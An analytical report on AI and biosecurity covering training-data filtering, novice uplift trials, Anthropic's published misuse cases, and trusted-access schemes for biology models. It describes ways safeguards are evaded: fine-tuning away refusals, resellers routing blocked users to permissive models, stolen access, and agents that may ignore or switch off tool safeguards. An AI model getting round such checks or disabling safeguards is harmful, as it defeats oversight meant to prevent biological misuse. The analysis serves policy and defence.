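GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review from August 2026, lists filtering alongside four other practices: training after pretraining, monitoring, access control and testing before release. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this kind of combination defence in depth. The idea is that an attacker who gets past one safeguard still has to get past the next. How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether the same people can defeat both:

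$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{refusals fail}) \times P(\text{filter fails} \mid \text{refusals have failed})$$

If a model's refusals and the filtering of its training data each fail against 20 per cent of attackers, and the failures are independent, both fail against 4 per cent. But someone who can fine-tune away a model's refusals already has much of the skill needed to train it on the missing material. If 80 per cent of those who defeat the refusals can also defeat the filter, both safeguards fail against 16 per cent of attackers, and the filter adds very little protection. The second calculation is probably closer to the truth for an open-weight model. A hosted model has safeguards that fail for more varied reasons, such as account checks and monitoring, so a filter should add more there.

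Developers still have good reasons to filter training data. Filtering takes little compute compared with the rest of pretraining, it seems to do little harm to other abilities when the target is narrow, and its effect lasts when an ordinary customer adapts the model. It also leaves less dangerous knowledge for a clever prompt to draw out, which is useful because other safeguards can be bypassed. The *International AI Safety Report* update says that skilled attackers given ten attempts still get past safeguards about half the time. For a small biological model meant for public download, the developer has few alternatives to filtering except withholding the weights.

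The case for relying mainly on other safeguards is that filtering fails against the people developers worry about most, those with skill, time and access to data. A company can also update a monitoring system within days when somebody discovers a new danger, but it can't change a filter once pretraining begins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

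This is mostly an argument about where to spend effort for a hosted model, and a company can do both, but for an open-weight model it affects whether to release the weights at all. AISI notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. O'Brien, who led the filtering work in Deep Ignorance, has since written on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough, that companies may be treating it as more robust than it is, and that the original work could have made this clearer.

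Outsiders usually can't check whether filtering worked. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had said by 2025 that they filtered their pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much of it, or how they knew the filter had worked. A developer who wants to cite filtering as a reason to release a model could fine-tune the filtered model as hard as OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss and publish how much of the missing ability came back.

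## Do higher test scores mean greater danger in the real world?

A high score on a biology test shows that a model can give good answers. For harm to follow, someone has to want to cause it, get a sound plan, carry it out by hand, and obtain materials and equipment without anyone stepping in. As a rough model, the expected number of successful attacks in a year is

$$N \times p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{bench}} \times p_{\text{supply}}$$

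where $N$ is the number of people who seriously try and the other terms are their chances of getting through each stage.

Test scores bear mainly on $p_{\text{plan}}$. A probability can't exceed 1, so perfect advice at that stage can multiply the expected number of attacks by at most $1/p_{\text{plan}}$. If would-be attackers could already find a workable plan half the time, a perfect adviser would at most double the danger. If they could find one only once in fifty tries, it might raise the danger fiftyfold. A model's score is the same in both cases. (The terms are not really separate. Good troubleshooting advice also raises $p_{\text{bench}}$, and more people may try if the work looks easier.)

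Few groups have seriously tried to make biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, tried in the 1990s and failed. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point treats the cult's record as a reason to doubt the fear after 2001 that al-Qaeda could carry out a large biological attack. The record is less reassuring if the cult failed for lack of technical advice, since a model might supply that. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to convert test results into estimates of risk, and notes that experts disagree widely, especially about lone attackers.

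### Trials with people

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources alone. Researchers measure it by giving one group a model and another group only the internet. Unlike a benchmark, this kind of trial tests whether people can turn the model's answers into results.

The table compares three trials: *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). In each trial, the comparison group had the internet but no AI.

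| Trial | Participants | AI models | Main result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks in a laboratory | Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in mid-2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Ratio of 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices, about three days in a laboratory | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 finished at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without | Too few people for a firm result |
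| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices working at computers, up to 13 hours on a task | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI | Odds ratio of 4.16, 95% interval 2.63 to 6.87 |

These models are old by the field's standards. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and by December 2026 even the newest model in the 153-person trial was more than 15 months old.

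### Little help at the bench

The 153-person trial is the largest of its kind. Participants worked alone on five basic laboratory tasks, three of which formed a core sequence modelled on the steps of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

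Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it. With numbers this small, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because only 6.6 per cent succeeded without AI, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent. The trial is still strong evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the success rate to 40 per cent, about 31 people in that group would have finished.

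The other measurements suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded in keeping cells alive in culture, compared with 55.3 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. An analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added that analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

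The participants' records help to explain why such capable models helped so little. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes when analysing DNA sequences, which a novice had no way of spotting. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if much of the difficulty was in seeing how to do something.

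Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their smaller study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, who had never worked in a biology lab. Three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it, but this difference could be due to chance. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would end up in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck. The paper gives the control group's total after a second attempt as three out of five, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. The researchers call the study a pilot, and it is most useful as a guide to running such studies.

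The UK's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times likelier to write a workable plan for a difficult virology procedure with AI than with the internet alone. It also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that models helped more with troubleshooting than experts with doctorates did. The first result is about writing a plan, so it doesn't contradict the finding that few novices could complete the work. The result about laboratory tasks is harder to reconcile with the larger trial. The tasks may have been easier or the novices better supported, and the result doesn't show how many would have succeeded without a model.

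### More help at the computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on written and computational work. They describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the figure in that form, but it is an odds ratio. Starting from 5 per cent accuracy, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1+0.22} \approx 0.18$$

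so accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is still a big improvement.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts using the internet scored 22.2 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. On the fourth, a test of routine molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent and the experts scored 32.5 per cent.

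Evaluators also give most of these tests directly to models, and on most of them the best model working alone outscored the novices using models. So the trial partly measured how well people could pass on a model's answer. That is relevant to misuse, but it isn't independent evidence that the answer would work in a laboratory. Also, only 47 of the 57 participants were randomly assigned. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

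AI gave no advantage on one task, a long virology design problem, where the group without it averaged 58 per cent and the group with it 53. The researchers had given everyone the paper that the problem was based on. They suspect this left little for a model to add, as one would expect if $p_{\text{plan}}$ was already high.

Nearly 90 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion is too strong, because at least some of the tests leave out openly hazardous material, and there is little reason for a model to refuse a harmless question.

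### Do benchmarks overstate the danger?

OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on written questions. But novices who had access to it for eight weeks finished the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices who did not.

Specialists had expected a different result. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the trial's outcome before the results were in.

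| Group | Predicted success without AI | Predicted success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is to learn. Their error is a reason to be careful with other expert opinion on the subject. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 per cent of whom believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or will do so within two to three years. They may be right, but such a survey measures how worried experts are rather than what AI can do.

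Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with "major" defined as at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. The median estimate fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after the forecasters learned the trial's results. It rose to 0.7 per cent when they considered an imaginary future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. They judged that making novices five times as successful in the lab would roughly double the risk of an outbreak, because much of that risk depends on other things.

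The opposing argument is that the trials are out of date and studied the wrong people. A co-author of the 153-person trial, writing for METR (2026), says that four new leading models came out while it was running. Preparing the trial took a team of four more than a year. Since the trial, scores on virology questions have risen further and models have become able to carry out long computer tasks by themselves, so a trial of 2025 models can't show what a beginner could do with newer ones.

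The larger gap in the evidence concerns skilled users, since none of the three trials in the table included them. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and handle the equipment, so the weaknesses that held back the novices would matter less. Someone trained in a neighbouring field might benefit most, because a model could fill in what they don't know. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates did better on written planning exercises with the model than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. Testing experts in the laboratory would be harder because, as METR points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work itself could be dangerous.

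Some of the trial conditions made AI look weaker than it is, but others made the work easier than it would be for an actual attacker. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and the materials, and split the work into separate tasks. An attacker would have to arrange all of this and join the steps together.

The sceptics therefore have the better evidence, but only on a narrow question. Benchmarks exaggerated what a novice could do in a laboratory with the models of mid-2025. That result can't be extended to experts, to computer-based work or to the models of late 2026. NTI's spring 2026 review, by Teran, also separates hands-on tasks, where novices did not yet get significant help, from computational biology, where they got a lot.

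More frequent trials would help. METR proposes running one about every six months to check whether the cheaper tests can be trusted. The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of some benchmarks. But the proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial turns out badly. An open-weight model has to be tested before release, and a trial as long as the 2025 one could delay the release by eight weeks.

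### Models trained for biology

All of these trials used general models rather than models fine-tuned for biology. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention Biomni Lab, a newer system specialised in biology that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols.

Nobody knows how much the gains from fine-tuning matter in practice. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on troubleshooting questions about unpublished protocols. Better advice on failed experiments might have helped some of the novices succeed, and more reliable sequence analysis would have helped with the task on which the general models made so many mistakes. But if most people failed because they couldn't perform the techniques, better advice would have changed little. A trained biologist might benefit more than a novice from the same improvement.

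The obvious experiment would have three groups, one with only the internet, one with a general model and one with a version of that model fine-tuned on biology. The difficulty is its size. To detect a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

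people. If the general model gets 5 per cent of novices through the core tasks and the fine-tuned version gets 10 per cent through, that comes to about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as in the 2025 trial. Researchers could make do with fewer by choosing easier tasks or by measuring how far people get.

The same gap exists for models modified for harm. OpenAI did not publish a trial of how much its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss would help a person.

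### Five cases from Anthropic

Records of how people use a model are another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and said that the people involved were working scientists and that it was not accusing them of intending harm.

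Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned toxins. All of the researchers had got around the controls that keep people in certain countries from using Claude, and the help they received varied a great deal:

- In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The investigation led to a reseller that served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later set up the service to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.
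- In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept this work on its weakest ones, and Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical.
- In the third, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The filter did not block it.
- In the two toxin cases, the work went ahead largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were specialists studying new compounds that might also become medicines.

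Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The dispute is about what the scientists were doing. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who reviewed the report before publication, told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*) that the report provided real-world evidence for the concern that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI. Anthropic was more cautious. Its representative, Klein, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but found the involvement of a military institution concerning.

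Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, disagreed with the more alarming interpretation. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes him as saying that the pathogens in question already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". The US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence of a weapons programme before drawing any conclusion. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could involve legitimate scientists trying to get the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

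Koblentz's side has the stronger argument about intent. Anthropic's regional blocks give every scientist in the blocked countries a reason to hide, whatever they study, so secrecy is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would otherwise be. The cases are also poor evidence of uplift, since nobody knows how the same projects would have gone without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time but may not make the experiment more likely to succeed.

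The cases do show that trained biologists, some of whom probably have access to the relevant laboratories and materials, want these models enough to evade controls. The bench trials did not include such users. Anthropic concludes from the cases that state-linked groups are doing significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls. It does not take the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer.

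### Agents that run biological models

Specialised biological models have so far been hard to use. Besides knowing the biology, a user often has to run them from the command line and write extra software. The Frontier Model Forum is concerned that AI agents built on general language models can increasingly do this work for the user. The risk can therefore grow even if the biological model does not improve, because more people can use it.

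The trial results make this concern more plausible. Novices gained most from AI on computer-based work, but they still did worse than the models alone on most tests. An agent that does the work itself avoids the losses that occur when a novice asks the wrong question or ignores a good answer. Experts could gain too. GovAI notes that an expert can use agents to test and revise far more designs than before.

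Agents may also weaken the limits that developers place on biological models. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they could help people undo data filtering or rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. It also cites experimental work suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore them or switch them off. It advises testing agents and biological tools together, since a safe result for each one separately does not show that the combination is safe.

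The Forum based its brief on conversations with experts and describes the risks as preliminary. RAND's tests support only the first part of the argument, that agents can choose and start up the tools. Even a good design has to work in a laboratory, where most of the novices in the 2025 trial failed. That obstacle may not last. GovAI expects that automating laboratory work may also become possible, with models learning from the experiments they run.

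## Who should have access to models trained for biology?

Trusted access is a middle option between selling a biology model to everyone and keeping it in-house. The company hosting the model gives a model with fewer restrictions only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. That model can answer questions that a public chatbot would decline, so safety depends mainly on who gets access and what they do with it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use trusted access for biology, but in quite different ways.

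### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to organisations rather than to the general public. According to OpenAI's system card, reviewers ask whether an applicant has a legitimate life-science mission and a credible use for the model, whether anyone oversees its research, and whether it can control who uses the model. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which help confirm their identity. Government bodies have a separate route for approved work such as biodefence and preparing for outbreaks.

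OpenAI vets the customer organisation, which then decides which individuals can use the model and handles much of the safeguarding. The customer has to restrict the model to staff with a legitimate need, give them no more access than they need, remove people who no longer need it, and guard against misuse by its employees.

After approving a customer, OpenAI continues to check that the customer's use matches the approved purpose. It runs classifiers (small AI systems that sort text into categories) to look for signs of weapons work, and also draws on account activity, information from customers and, where available, specialist reviewers. If something looks wrong, OpenAI can ask for an explanation, narrow the customer's access, demand security fixes or end the arrangement.

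OpenAI also uses automated monitors to block unsafe answers from its flagship models in real time, but it chose not to do this for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. If the model fails to refuse a weapons request, no separate filter will block the answer. The system card gives no reason, but a likely one is that a filter designed for the public would raise false alarms and interrupt much of the work the model is meant to support.

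If the model's refusals fail, a user has the answer before anyone reviews it, and revoking the account won't take the information back. A later review could still help, because someone would probably need weeks or months in a laboratory to act on the answer. But OpenAI doesn't promise to review anything within a particular time. It says the review process depends on how the customer runs the model and what information OpenAI has.

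### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells one model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and computer security and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Fable's biology safeguards use a classifier to detect biology tasks that Anthropic considers too risky. A less capable Claude Opus model answers those requests instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

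Scientists who want Mythos apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June 2026, VKTR, a technology news site, reported that the company planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for some biomedical researchers. The programme that followed is more cautious, loosening the safeguards for professional research but not removing them. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, according to the model's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

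OpenAI's arrangement is slightly safer if an attacker defeats the safeguards on the public model. Getting past Fable's classifiers would give the attacker the full ability of Mythos, whereas getting past GPT-5.5's filters would give access only to GPT-5.5, which never had GPT-Rosalind's extra biology training. The difference is small because that training produced only one substantial gain on OpenAI's risk tests.

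### The cost to legitimate research

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model might help attackers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone.

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected when they learned that Fable 5, which Anthropic was promoting for drug discovery, would send biology and chemistry questions to an older model. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

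VKTR reported that all of Fable 5's safeguards together came into play in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Most sessions presumably had nothing to do with biology, so a biologist might still see a fallback in nearly every session, even if a programmer never sees one.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules its classifier learns from and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85 per cent fewer biology requests away from Fable. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually reach Fable, and doctors get more help with clinical work. Taken at face value, the figure means Anthropic was later content for Fable to answer about six in every seven of the biology requests that the original filter diverted. In September, however, the company described the 85 per cent more narrowly, as a fall in false alarms on elementary biology and medical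 questions. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement does not include a figure for how much gets through.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained barred, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same month, Anthropic offered a plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories, but its *Expanding support for scientists* says biologists and chemists on the plan would still be limited to Opus models.

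Molecular design is an example of what those researchers were missing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that attach to 12 targets and sent the designs to outside laboratories for testing. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. At those rates, a laboratory that needs five working proteins would need to make and test about 10 designs instead of 33 to 50.

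Opus models may not be far behind Mythos, though. On a later protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 82.6. Researchers in the verification programme can also get Opus with looser biology safeguards, which might serve many of them nearly as well as Mythos. The small gap is also a safety concern, because if the two models are about equally good at a task, sending a dangerous request to Opus only reduces the risk if Opus's own safeguards stop it.

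### NTI's proposal and current practice

OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote rules for their own language models. In a January 2026 report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a general scheme for access to biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins or predict the properties of a virus. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises the report.

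NTI wants developers to match the checks on users to the danger of the tool, while keeping access fair for legitimate researchers. It sets out four levels of risk. A program that predicts which proteins interact would be at the lowest level, and a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with laboratory data to confirm its predictions, would be at the highest. The checks range from none to requiring both oversight by the user's institution and documents describing the specific project.

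The checks also depend on how people get the tool. Hosting a model lets the developer keep control of it, and NTI argues that hosting can also widen access. This is plausible, because a laboratory without powerful computers may find a hosted model much easier to use than a downloaded one.

Few developers offer their biology models solely through a hosted programming interface, the arrangement that NTI recommends for keeping control. Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 AI models for biology released since September 2024, including general language models, and only 3.8 per cent were restricted in this way. Some safeguard was documented for 95 per cent of the leading language models, but for only 1.4 per cent of the other biological models, or roughly 17 models.

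The 1.4 per cent figure may overstate the problem, because many biological models do nothing dangerous, and NTI itself would require no checks for the lowest-risk tools. The important number is how many high-risk models lack safeguards, which can't be worked out from a count of all models. It is more troubling that only 2.5 per cent of the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and that most of those were leading language models. NTI's scheme starts with developers deciding how risky their tools are, and hardly any developers of biological models have published evidence that they considered the risk.

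Part of the reason is that universities produce most of these models. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by a member of academic promotion committees, points out that such committees took years to start rewarding researchers for open software and won't readily give the same credit for a restricted release. A university laboratory would also have to pay to host its model for years, long after its grant may have run out. In NTI's own case studies, national laboratories, international collaborations and small organisations all had trouble finding help with assessing risks or managing access. Without money for hosting and someone to advise on risk, the scheme would place its heaviest demands on developers with the fewest resources.

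### How well can anyone screen users?

The best argument for checking users is that requests alone often don't reveal what someone intends. Anthropic cites live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A reviewer who knows that a question about growing a virus came from an established vaccine company can judge its purpose better than a classifier that sees only the question.

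Because dangerous applicants are rare, most of the people rejected by even a good check will be harmless. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply for access to a model and ten of them want to misuse it. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else will turn away about 500 honest applicants, so fewer than 2 per cent of the people it rejects will be dangerous.

A stricter check might catch all ten but reject 20 per cent of the honest applicants, or about 2,000 people. Switching to it stops one more attacker and costs another 1,500 scientists their access. The switch is worthwhile if

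$$H > 1{,}500\,c$$

where $H$ is the expected harm from letting one attacker in and $c$ is the cost of wrongly rejecting one scientist. If a single attacker has even a small chance of starting a pandemic with the model's help, $H$ could be enormous and the stricter check would be right. But $H$ should include only the harm that the model adds. If the attacker could do nearly as well with a public model, $H$ may be small, and the laboratory trials so far have not measured how much a model adds for trained biologists.

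Outsiders can't yet do this calculation for a real programme. OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't report how many applicants the company turns away or how often its decisions are wrong.

### Insiders and stolen access

Vetting organisations does little to stop a trusted employee with bad intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Such an employee would have a legitimate employer, relevant training and a plausible reason to ask advanced questions. OpenAI sensibly requires customers to manage insider risk, but this relies on them to spot problems among their own staff.

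Privacy makes outside supervision harder. Drug companies don't want an AI company storing their unpublished research, so Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Automated monitoring continues, but by default the customer carries out any human review. This works well when one employee misuses the model and the employer wants to know, but it's much weaker when the organisation itself is misusing it.

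People can also get access without passing the checks. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group that had reportedly reached a restricted Anthropic model within days of its launch. A more ordinary example is the resellers in Anthropic's September misuse report, who had served scientists in blocked countries. Approved accounts are valuable because most people can't have one, so holders have a reason to share or sell them.

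The checks are still useful because they force an attacker to steal an account, deceive a reviewer or recruit an insider, each of which takes effort and risks discovery. They probably work best against a lone beginner and less well against a government programme that can set up a convincing research institute.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

OpenAI's conditions are easiest for large organisations to meet. A pharmaceutical company already has a security department, formal rules about who can use which system, and lawyers to fill in the forms. A six-person university group may be just as trustworthy but have none of these. The same goes for a public-health laboratory in a poor country, which an American company may also find harder to verify because business records there are less complete.

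Access can depend more on nationality than on trustworthiness. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it limited the model to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. Earlier in the summer, US export controls had required Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the technology news site DIGIT. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic prepared to restore Fable 5 worldwide but at first brought back Mythos 5 only for some American organisations. A laboratory in Nairobi or São Paulo that relied on either model would have lost access through no fault of its own.

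OpenAI has tried to reduce the inequality, at least for defensive work. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which the company pays for approved developers to use GPT-Rosalind on projects such as detecting outbreaks early and screening DNA orders. Qualified developers anywhere in the world, including universities and nonprofits, can apply, but they still have to satisfy OpenAI that they can keep the model secure. OpenAI also gave access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development.

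A university, hospital network or regional health body could help smaller laboratories by applying once and managing access for many groups. It could pay for the security and verify people it already knows. But a single approval would then cover far more people, so a careless administrator could do more damage.

Unequal access is also a safety problem. Outbreaks often begin in places with poor laboratories, and the scientists there may need the best diagnostic and vaccine tools first. A rule that keeps a model from them is unfair and can lead to more deaths, and a calculation like the one above should include both harms in $c$.

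### Customers who fine-tune hosted models

Letting customers fine-tune a hosted model adds a further difficulty, because the company may have checked only the original model. Companies that sell fine-tuning generally describe their safeguards in broad terms, such as usage policies that forbid weapons work and automated checks for harmful content, and say much less about biology in particular. OpenAI's account of the safeguards on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 doesn't mention fine-tuning by customers, so it's unclear whether an approved laboratory could train the model further on its own data.

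General content checks are poorly suited to detecting this risk. They can recognise threats or abuse in a training set, but a table of protein measurements contains no offensive language, whatever its purpose. The provider could learn more by running its biology tests on the customer's fine-tuned model and comparing the scores with the original model's, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and GPT-5.5. If the scores rose sharply in a sensitive area, the provider could ask the customer why before letting anyone use the fine-tuned model.

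A company that already knows its customer can better judge whether the training data fits the approved project. It would be reasonable to require stricter vetting for fine-tuning than for ordinary use.

### When similar models are free to download

Access rules for a hosted model lose much of their value once people can download one that is about as good. If SecureBio's estimate that downloadable models lag hosted ones by four months is roughly right, trusted access for a new model mostly delays wider access to similar capabilities by a few months.

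When Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Anthropic had no clear timeline for wider access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By August, it had enrolled the first life scientists in its access programme, and by 9 November, it was inviting biomedical research organisations in general to apply. Many legitimate researchers may therefore have waited as long for the June model's full biology abilities as an open-weight equivalent was expected to take. If a company wants defenders to benefit from the delay before open-weight models catch up, it has to give them access early, which means building the verification programme before it releases the model.

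No new access rule will stop people with suitable data from building on specialised biological models whose weights are already public. Epoch AI found that developers had released the weights of about 23 per cent of the biological models in its database. It also found that 253 of the models were fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, most often of ESM-2, a family of protein models with public weights.

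Access controls could still be worthwhile after open models catch up. A hosted service produces records of misuse, and Anthropic could not have described its five cases without them. Hosted models may also be easier to use or better at long projects than an open model with similar test scores. However, people who fail the checks can go elsewhere, as one of the resellers did, and honest applicants still have to fill in the forms.

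Companies should therefore expect to loosen some restrictions over time. Blocking a task gains little once a downloadable model can do it equally well, and OpenAI used the same marginal reasoning to justify releasing gpt-oss. Acting on this argument is less risky with a hosted model than with a released one, because the company can tighten the rules again if the argument turns out to be wrong.

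## Should some biological data be restricted?

Filtering a biological model's training data gives little protection if other people can easily get the missing data and add it back. Some biosecurity researchers therefore want governments to control access to a small part of biological data before developers can train on it.

### Why data limits what a model can learn

Sequencing a genome has become cheap, but finding out what a sequence does usually takes an experiment with skilled people and special equipment, and the result may hold only for the conditions tested. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because laboratories had spent decades determining them by experiment and depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Most of biology has no such archive. The National Academies reported in 2025 that high-quality data sets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein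 sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on the findings.

The physician and biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) told a US House subcommittee in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* that a lack of high-quality data currently limits biological models. This scarcity holds back useful and harmful models alike. In *Bioinfohazards*, an interview for The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Pannu called the most sensitive data a "potentially useful choke point" because producing it takes money, a laboratory and expertise. Models and code are much harder to control because academics share them openly.

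Besides Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, two developers' tests of their own models suggest that withholding data works. A version of the protein model ESM3 trained without virus data did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks than one trained with it. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, says the model's performance on these tasks was effectively random, although the team had no unfiltered version for comparison.

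The National Academies committee also thought that biological models depend on data, but it drew nearly the opposite conclusion. It recommended that US agencies pay for more biological data, prepare it for AI and make it public.

### Five levels of access

The most detailed proposal for restricting data is a system of five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, published it with Pannu and others in *Science* in February 2026. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), matches each level to a set of controls.

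| Level | Who could use the data | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | People with an account | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads, alerts for unusual behaviour, a record of the stated purpose |
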